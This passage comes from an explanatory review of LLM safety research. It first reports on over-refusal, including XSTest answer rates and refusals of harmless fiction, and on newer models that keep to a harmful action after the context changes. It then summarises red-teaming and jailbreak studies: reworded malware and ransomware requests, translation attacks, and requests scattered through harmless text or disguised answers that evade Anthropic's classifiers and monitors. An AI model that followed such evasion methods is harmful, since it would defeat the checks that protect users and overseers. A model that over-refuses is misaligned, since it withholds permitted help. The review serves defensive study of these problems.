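| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on CHASE rewrites lowered the average score across the five attacks by 43.2%, while training on PAIR prompts lowered it by 28.6%. These figures understate the difference because the training data for the PAIR model included one of the five attacks. On the other four, the average score fell by 51% with CHASE rewrites and by only 9% with PAIR prompts. The training procedure was the same, so the difference came from the source of the examples.

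The attacker had learned to reframe requests, and training on its output did not improve refusals in other languages. On translated JailbreakBench requests, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 and the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. Two more rounds of attack and defence brought the total reduction over the five families to 76%, but the translation score on JailbreakBench was still 0.104. In the third round, the attacker avoided a refusal 76% of the time, up from 51% in the first, although its average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

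The defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts but answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Hu and colleagues measured 66% for the slightly older Llama 3 8B without extra training. The defender answered 96% of harmless questions about public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those about violence in settings such as games. Many of the attacker's rewrites used fiction, while the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions. In training, fiction was therefore a sign of harm. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with most of the loss in subjects such as mathematics and science.

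### Red-teaming for unfamiliar goals

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The CHASE attacker automates this for ordinary harmful requests, but developers may also worry about failures that their safety classifiers do not recognise, such as leaking data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) aimed to train an attacker that could work towards any goal described in words.

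Automated attackers can have coverage gaps too. In one experiment, a large language model turned each goal into specific examples, possible disguises for the request, and a marking scheme. Qwen3-8B was then trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks that satisfied the marking scheme. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on goals left out of training, where a version trained against a different model reached 38%. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but the gain was clearly much smaller on the new goals. On some of these, success peaked early and then fell, a sign that the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

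Although the trained model's attacks succeeded more often, the successful ones were on average slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding a reward for diversity, which helped in some runs and made others collapse. They left training a defender on these attacks to future work, so they did not measure whether the method improves protection or increases over-refusal.

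### Choosing examples by their features

Large safety datasets already contain a lot of variety, but also much repetition. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the variety in a set of only 2,400 examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. People can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it. One feature in this study responded to text about biological weapons.

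To find features related to safety, they compared how often each one was active in safety data and in general data:

$$\text{Score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}}-\log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of prompts that activate feature $j$. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The logarithms favour features that are rare but distinctive. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores about 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4. Every feature with a positive score counts as related to safety. A program then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. If it did not divide by length, it would favour long prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and the trained model would handle short harmful requests less well.

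This method supplied 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 starting points for harmless prompts that look dangerous. Other models rewrote the starting points until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger model judged them harmless. An expert checked 200 of the results and accepted 91%.

Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no earlier safety training on each of several datasets. The table averages the results over six sets of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and five sets of harmless ones:

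| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected harmful and harmless prompts | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Selected harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Random sample of TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

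The small mixed set had the best overall balance, on Qwen3.5-9B as well. Compared with the full TRIDENT-Edge set, from which its harmful prompts came, it roughly halved over-refusal but doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Most of this difference came from its harmless lookalikes. Harmful prompts selected by their features did about as well as a random sample of the same size, and the full set, eight times as large, was only slightly better.

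Selection helped more in another comparison. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples from a related dataset, TRIDENT-Core, in several ways. Their method led to unsafe answers on 17% and 10% of two sets of jailbreaks, compared with 24% and 20% for random selection. They tested on separate benchmarks but did not deliberately leave out whole attack families, so their results are weaker evidence about unseen attacks than those of the CHASE experiment.

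### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic has used varied synthetic data to train separate classifiers that monitor a model's conversations. In preliminary experiments described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that training the model itself on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. Their classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

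A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Programs then translate and paraphrase them or add known types of jailbreak, alone and in combination. Another model generates further attacks, and a pool of harmless conversations helps reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway.

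Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, all seeking answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques and alterations absent from the generated training data. The protected model blocked 95% of them, and the same model with only its own safety training blocked 14%. Detection generally improved with more training data and with more types of alteration. The researchers had set the classifiers' thresholds with the help of their jailbreak collection, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

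The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on questions about chemistry. About 180 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system refused less partly because its list of permitted content was longer. Its refusal rate is also low because the classifiers cover a narrow subject that most users never mention, so their figures are not comparable with XSTest results for a model that has to handle every kind of request.

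### Gaps that more examples did not close

Further red-teaming found two classes of attack that the classifiers missed. In one, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with both by giving a single classifier the request and the answer together. The existing input classifier could already process the two together without any special training. The gap came from the limited text each classifier received, and extra examples of disguised answers would not have supplied the missing context.

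Later versions reduced the cost. Most conversations now get only a check by a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. A larger classifier examines the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by red-teamers | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
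|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed. The gain in protection is less certain than the reduction in computation from earlier systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Experts outside the main programme also found jailbreaks for the third system in the table that worked on all the target questions, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

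Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the scattered and disguised kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The loss varied a lot, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers. They also found that training the probe on more than a quarter of the data did not improve it.

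Real conversations can reveal misuse that nobody thought to include in a constitution. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and the model assesses the safety of the conversation. Since June 2026, the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the reference is another classifier, these percentages leave out any misuse that both systems miss.

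## How uneven are learned safety boundaries when measured?

Learned safety boundaries are uneven, though less so than some studies suggest. In the best-controlled test, on models from 2024 and 2025, changing the wording, language or framing led to unsafe answers for 5% to 13% of the harmful requests that the models had originally handled safely. The much larger numbers in other studies partly reflect chance, a loose definition of a paraphrase, or the researchers' choice of cut-off.

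### What counts as uneven

A safety boundary is uneven if the model's decision switches between similar prompts when the correct decision does not. Finding two similar prompts with opposite decisions is not enough to show this, because every model that refuses some prompts and answers others has such pairs. If you change a refused prompt into an answered one word by word, the decision must switch at some step.

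Researchers can look for unevenness by comparing decisions on close paraphrases, counting how often the decision switches along a path between two inputs, or measuring how sharply the boundary bends. In the two-dimensional example, a path around the right half of the disc at radius 0.95 stays inside the harmful region, but the decision switches about 80 times along it, twice for each tooth.

How uneven a boundary appears depends on how distance between prompts is measured, and no simple measure tracks meaning reliably. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their letters but have different meanings. Embeddings capture more of the meaning, but they often place sentences on the same topic close together even when the requests are opposite. Paths between prompts are even harder to define, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any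 sentence.

A boundary can also be in the wrong place without being uneven. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general willingness to refuse. If a model refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

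where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has $d'=2.56$ and $c=0$. If new instructions raise these shares to 95% and 18%, $d'$ stays the same and $c$ falls to $-0.37$, so the boundary has only moved.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied this method to 13 models, varying the system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction to a model. Every model had a stronger bias towards refusing under system prompts that favoured refusing than under ones that favoured answering. Changes in discrimination were smaller and varied between models.

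### Paraphrases of harmless prompts

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for unevenness on the harmless side of the boundary. They drew 2,000 prompts from three collections used to study over-refusal and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, their dataset, ParaGuard, had 10,724 prompts. They then calculated a confusion rate for each model:

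1. Give the model every prompt and sort the prompts into refused and accepted.
2. For each refused prompt, find the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings.
3. Score each of these five pairs by how differently the model processes the two prompts. The score gives a weight of 0.4 to differences between the embeddings of their words, 0.1 to differences in how likely the model finds each word, and 0.5 to the difference in how predictable it finds the whole prompt.
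4. Average the five scores. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an average of at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Average score | Standard deviation | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 0.028 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 0.038 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.034 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 0.033 | 6.1% |
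| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 0.030 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with 2 of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate can hide a very uneven boundary.

Much of this hundredfold difference comes from the cut-off. The two average scores differ by only 0.067, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but far above Qwen's. If the scores follow bell curves with the averages and standard deviations in the table, about 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's should exceed 0.75, which is close to the reported rates. With a cut-off of 0.70, the shares would be about 83% and 19%, so Mistral would still look worse, but by a factor of about four.

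A high score also may not indicate unevenness. The score rises when a model processes two prompts differently, which is expected if the prompts really are different. The calculation sets no minimum similarity for the five accepted neighbours, which can come from anywhere in the dataset. Each model's score also uses its own embeddings and probabilities, so two models may score differently for reasons unrelated to refusal. A more direct measure would be the share of paraphrase clusters in which a model refuses some prompts and accepts others.

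The paraphrases may not be very close. Each needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original prompt, which allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between their embeddings. Two paraphrases on opposite sides of the original can therefore be 106 degrees apart, with a similarity of $-0.28$. Some paraphrases also softened or hardened key words, which can change what a prompt asks for.

The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which also occur in helpful answers. If this method wrongly flagged 1% of the answers, it would add about 100 false refusals, a fifth of Mistral's total.

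Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's confusion was highest for low-risk paraphrases and lowest for risky-looking ones. The percentages imply very small counts: 19 of 32 refusals for low-risk paraphrases that shared many letters with the original, and 5 of 18 for risky-looking ones that shared few. Low-risk paraphrases that shared few letters had about the same rate as the risky-looking ones, at 3 of 11. Overlap in letters may therefore explain the pattern better than risk does.

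### Rewording requests that a model has refused

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests for malicious software and related texts that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each one 25 times, and read the answers himself. He counted an answer as an escape if it gave at least some of the harmful content.

| Model | Original requests | Rewordings tested | Escapes | Requests with at least one escape |
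|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 1,625 | 71 (4.4%) | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 1,649 | 87 (5.3%) | 31.8% |

The content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 let through 24% of the rewordings that asked for the text of a ransomware note, but none that asked for malware code. The figures for GPT-4o were 16% and zero.

Heverin summarises the variation in a model's answers as refusal boundary entropy:

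$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where the $p_k$ are the shares of refusals, partly harmful answers and fully harmful answers. It is zero if all the answers are of one type and reaches its maximum, 1.58, if the three types are equally common. Over all rewordings, it was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. These totals add nothing to the overall rates, since they would be the same whether the escapes came from three requests or from sixty. The entropy for each separate request is more informative. Its median was zero for both models, so most requests had no escape at all.

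Some of the escapes may have been correct decisions, because the model may have refused the original request and given a general answer to a milder one. One style of rewording asked for a conceptual description instead of a working procedure, and another added limits, such as asking for non-operational information.

### Separating shape from chance

Chance alone can make a perfectly even boundary look uneven. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Suppose that every wording of every request has the same 5% chance of an escape. With ten independent wordings per request, the share of requests with at least one escape is

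$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

although no wording is any weaker than another.

By the same calculation, if every wording in Heverin's data were equally likely to escape, 25 wordings would produce at least one escape for 67% of requests with GPT-4o and 74% with GPT-4.1. He observed 28% and 32%, so the escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests. With GPT-4o, all 71 escapes came from 18 requests, about four each.

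This concentration shows that some requests are weaker than others, but it does not show that the wording matters. The results would look much the same if those 18 requests had a 16% chance of an escape under every wording and the other 47 had none. Let $p_{b,a}$ be the chance of an escape for wording $a$ of request $b$, and let $\bar p_b$ be its average over the wordings of that request. The variance of a single outcome then has three parts:

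$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_b(\bar p_b)}_{\text{between requests}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_a(p_{b,a})\big]}_{\text{between wordings}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{b,a}(1-p_{b,a})\big]}_{\text{between repeated answers}}$$

Only the middle part measures unevenness around a request, and separating it from the last part requires several answers to each wording.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the last part by leaving the wording alone. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the seed fixes the particular random choices. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table lists the share of prompts whose label changed at least once:

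| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers to 154 prompts under all five seeds at temperature 0, but the judge gave inconsistent labels to its answers on nine of them. The three-way labels also raised the figures. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text, where the right answer is least settled, were by far the least stable.

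Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, separated wording from chance more directly. They put 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature 0, each in its original form, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of Chinese and English, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. They also gave two of the models the original form five times. The repeated originals produced no new unsafe answers. The changes of form did, and they also led the models to refuse harmless prompts that they had answered before:

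| Model | Unsafe answer to the original form | Unsafe answer to at least one form | Safe at first, unsafe in another form | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18% |

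Zhou and colleagues found little sign of a coverage gap, which would make one form of request reliably more dangerous than the others. Chinese translation significantly raised GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe answers, from 7.6% to 13.5%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers in each of the four new forms than in the original, but those forms together drew unsafe answers to another 13% of the requests. Different requests failed in different forms, and harmless prompts also crossed the boundary, as we would expect if the boundary were uneven.

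Many of the failures still fell on the same requests. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests failed in at least one form, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if each form had failed independently at its measured rate.

The repeat test covered only GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, so we don't know how much chance contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's larger figure. Changes of meaning do not seem to explain that figure. The judge found that indirect questions preserved the intent only 82% of the time, but excluding every request whose intent had changed lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate from 27.8% to 25.9%.

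Researchers can also repeat every prompt many times, because a single answer cannot distinguish a prompt on a model's boundary from one far inside it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, define the boundary as the prompts that a model handles correctly about half the time. They collect 40 answers per prompt from each of nine models, which gives a measured rate of 50% a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

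### Models of repeated sampling

Statistical models of repeated attempts treat the chance of a harmful answer as something that varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the distribution has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests with at least one success in $N$ attempts is

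$$1-\frac{\mathrm B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{\mathrm B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $\mathrm B$ is the beta function. Values of about 0.137 and 3.0 reproduce Heverin's results for GPT-4o, with 4.4% of wordings escaping and 28% of requests affected after 25. The formula then predicts that 40% of requests would have an escape after 100 wordings. Equal odds for every request would predict 99%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, also separates the altered versions of a request from repeated answers to the same version. With $N$ versions and $M$ answers to each, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is

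$$1-\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_{b,a})^{M}\big]\big)^{N}\Big]$$

If $M=1$, the inner average is $1-\bar p_b$, so differences between versions of the same request don't affect the result. With more answers per version, they do. Suppose the average chance of a harmful answer is 5%. If every version has that chance, ten answers per version will produce at least one harmful answer for about 40% of versions. If one version in twenty always fails and the rest never do, only 5% of versions will produce one.

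Biroli collected 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of a request, using five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Results varied between versions, and in one small model, a simple readout of its internal activity before it began to answer explained 69% of that variation. The choice of version mattered much more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Gemma 2 9B. Most of the alterations were random shifts of the embeddings, so the findings may not hold for ordinary paraphrases, though a smaller test with changed characters gave similar results.

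The work also bears on how far results from a small test can be extrapolated. Earlier researchers had fitted a power law, in which the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer shrinks at a fixed rate each time the number of attempts doubles. Biroli found that the rate itself increases. When he used results from 100 versions to predict this share after up to 10,000, his model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta model by 1.7 to 1.9. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. A human check confirmed only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

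### Boundaries that researchers can map

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave language models 128 labelled pairs of numbers in a prompt and asked them to label a new pair. A straight line separated the two classes. Because the inputs had only two dimensions, the researchers could plot the model's decisions by asking it to label every point on a 50 by 50 grid.

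Older classification methods produced smooth boundaries on this task. All six language models, from one with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, produced irregular boundaries, with scattered patches of one class inside the other. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their boundaries were not visibly smoother. Giving Llama 2 7B up to 256 examples did not remove the patches, and reordering the same 32 examples changed the boundary for Llama 3 8B.

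These maps show that a model can be accurate and still have a ragged boundary, but they are weak evidence of how ragged a refusal boundary is, because the models learned the task from the prompt, whereas refusals come from training. Numbers that are close in value can also be quite different as text, which is the form a language model receives them in. Zhao and colleagues found similar patches on six text-classification tasks, but they gave the model two coordinates for each text instead of the text itself.

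Curvature is easiest to study in image classifiers, where every point between two pictures is also a picture. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, adds random noise to an image and records how often the class stays the same. The image's 0.7-persistence is the amount of noise at which this share falls to 70%. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $m$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction leaves the class unchanged with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. This equals 0.7 when

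$$\sigma\approx 1.9\,m$$

An image with much lower persistence sits in a small pocket, with another class on many sides. When persistence is much higher, the nearest part of the boundary is a narrow spike, which random noise seldom hits but an attacker can find.

Bell relates persistence to Ricci curvature, a measure of how a space bends. He also follows the classifier's decisions along straight lines between images, such as from a goldfinch to an altered copy classified as an indigo bunting, and measures the angle at which these lines cross the boundary. In his tests on handwritten digits, the boundary's shape depended on the training. With the strongest regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, the adversarial examples became very stable and lay well inside the wrong region rather than in thin pockets along its edge.

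### Newer models

The tests of rewording all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on later models is indirect. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict whether they would refuse a request. Their predictions were good overall but much worse for borderline requests. GPT-5.2's $d'$, a measure of how well its predictions separate the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, fell from 1.78 for clearly safe requests to 0.51 for those that only leaned safe. An irregular boundary could produce this drop, but so could a smooth one if the model's decisions near it are partly random.

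Newer models still make the obstinate error of keeping a decision after the facts have changed. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) found that when new information made a previously safe action harmful, GPT-5.4 stuck with that action in 23% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 44%.

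## Why does training leave the boundary so close to ordinary inputs?

Training rewards a model for classifying its examples correctly, and a boundary can do so while running very close to nearly all of them. An input made of thousands of numbers can change in thousands of independent directions, and the examples carry little information about most of these. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations and have tested some of them by intervention, changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect changes too. These tests support three explanations, which concern fragile but useful patterns in images, a shortage of data in an artificial problem, and repetitive openings in refusals. Only measurements support two explanations from 2026, one about the range of images that a network accepts as a cat or a truck, and the other about directions that lead from refusing to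 answering.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by

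$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon mn$$

Random changes of the same size partly cancel, so they shift the score by only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$ if the weights are all about equally large. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with $n=3072$, the attacker's changes shift the score about 55 times as much. A network can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on an alteration too small to see.

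KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) calls this explanation misleading, because adversarial examples can exist in two dimensions and need not exist in high dimensions. In its view, they depend on the angle of the boundary. Suppose that every input has a first coordinate of $+1$ or $-1$, which decides the class, and a second coordinate within 0.05 of zero. The score $x_1+10x_2$ classifies all these inputs correctly, since its second term never exceeds 0.5 in size. But its boundary is only $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.1$ from the point $(1,0)$, while the vertical boundary $x_1=0$ is 1 unit away. The second coordinate hardly varies in the data, so the tilt has little effect on the training loss.

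*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out another weakness in the linear explanation. If networks were exactly linear, a single step would find the worst allowed change to the input. Attacks that take many steps work better, so the curvature of the score must matter too.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks often fail because they have learned faint patterns in photographs that do help predict the class but that a small alteration can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. People don't notice them, but nothing in ordinary training favors the patterns that people do notice.

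The main evidence is an intervention on the training data, which works like this with birds and bicycles:

1. Alter each photograph of a bird slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a bicycle, and label it "bicycle". Alter the bicycles in the same way and label them "bird".
2. Train a new network on these pictures alone. To a person, every label is wrong.
3. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

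The new network does well on this test. From the visible content of its training pictures, it would have learned the opposite of the right answers, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. Those alterations must also contain patterns that occur in real photographs of birds and bicycles. This helps explain why an altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns.

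Not every adversarial example necessarily works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which use no predictive pattern and come from blind spots in one particular set of trained parameters. These bugs would probably transfer less well to other networks.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

No exact definition separates photographs of birds from other photographs, so it is hard to tell how far a learned boundary is from the true one. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, originally titled "Adversarial Spheres") avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must tell which sphere the point is on.

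A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, which kept the correct answer the same. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors were ordinary members of the two classes, which counts against the theory that adversarial examples exist only because attackers move inputs outside the region where real data lie.

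Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate, whatever the network. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In 500 dimensions, this gives:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
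|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

The argument has three steps.

1. Of all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, meaning all points above a certain height on the sphere. This is a known theorem of geometry.
2. In $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 when $n=500$. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies close to the equator.
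3. A cap that contains one point in a million starts 4.75 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.21. A typical point is about that far from it.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and all came close to this limit. Their boundaries were about as far from ordinary inputs as their error rates allowed. Better accuracy would increase this distance only slowly. Doubling it from 0.21 to 0.42 would require an error rate of about $10^{-21}$.

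A simpler network makes it possible to see the whole boundary. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but most of its coefficients were outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues give two counts, 325 and 394 out of 500.

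For example, suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.3 and the other half are 1.29, so that all of them are wrong. The boundary lies beyond the outer sphere along half of the axes, at 1.83, and within the inner sphere along the rest, at 0.88. But a random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.795, times the squared radius. This is about 0.80 on the inner sphere and 1.34 on the outer one, which are on the correct sides of 1, so fewer than one random point in ten billion is misclassified. Yet a typical point on the inner sphere becomes an error if it moves only about 0.21, shifting some of its length onto the axes with the larger coefficients.

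### What removes the errors on the spheres

After the simpler network trained on 50 million points instead of one million, all 500 of its coefficients were correct and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method that finds a robust classifier for the two spheres. Errors near ordinary inputs are therefore not inevitable in this task.

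Minimizing average loss can also leave the boundary close to ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect set of coefficients and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training lowers the average loss by making the network more confident about typical points, and this can move the boundary across rare ones.

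The design of a network can cause a related failure. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that a network could classify new points on two such spheres well but fail on the partner of every training point, meaning the point in the same direction from the centre on the other sphere. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explain this for infinitely wide networks. Let $x$ be a point at radius $r$ and $x'$ its partner at radius $r'$. Their scores are related by

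$$f(x')=\frac{r'}{r}\,f(x)+\beta^2\Big(1-\frac{r'}{r}\Big)\gamma$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its score, and $\gamma$ depends on the training set but not on $x$. With no bias, the two scores always have the same sign, so the network puts both points in the same class. Training fixes the score at each training point at $+1$ or $-1$, and a small bias is not enough to reverse the sign at its partner. When Bachmann and colleagues made the bias larger, the failure disappeared. It also disappeared beyond a critical number of training points.

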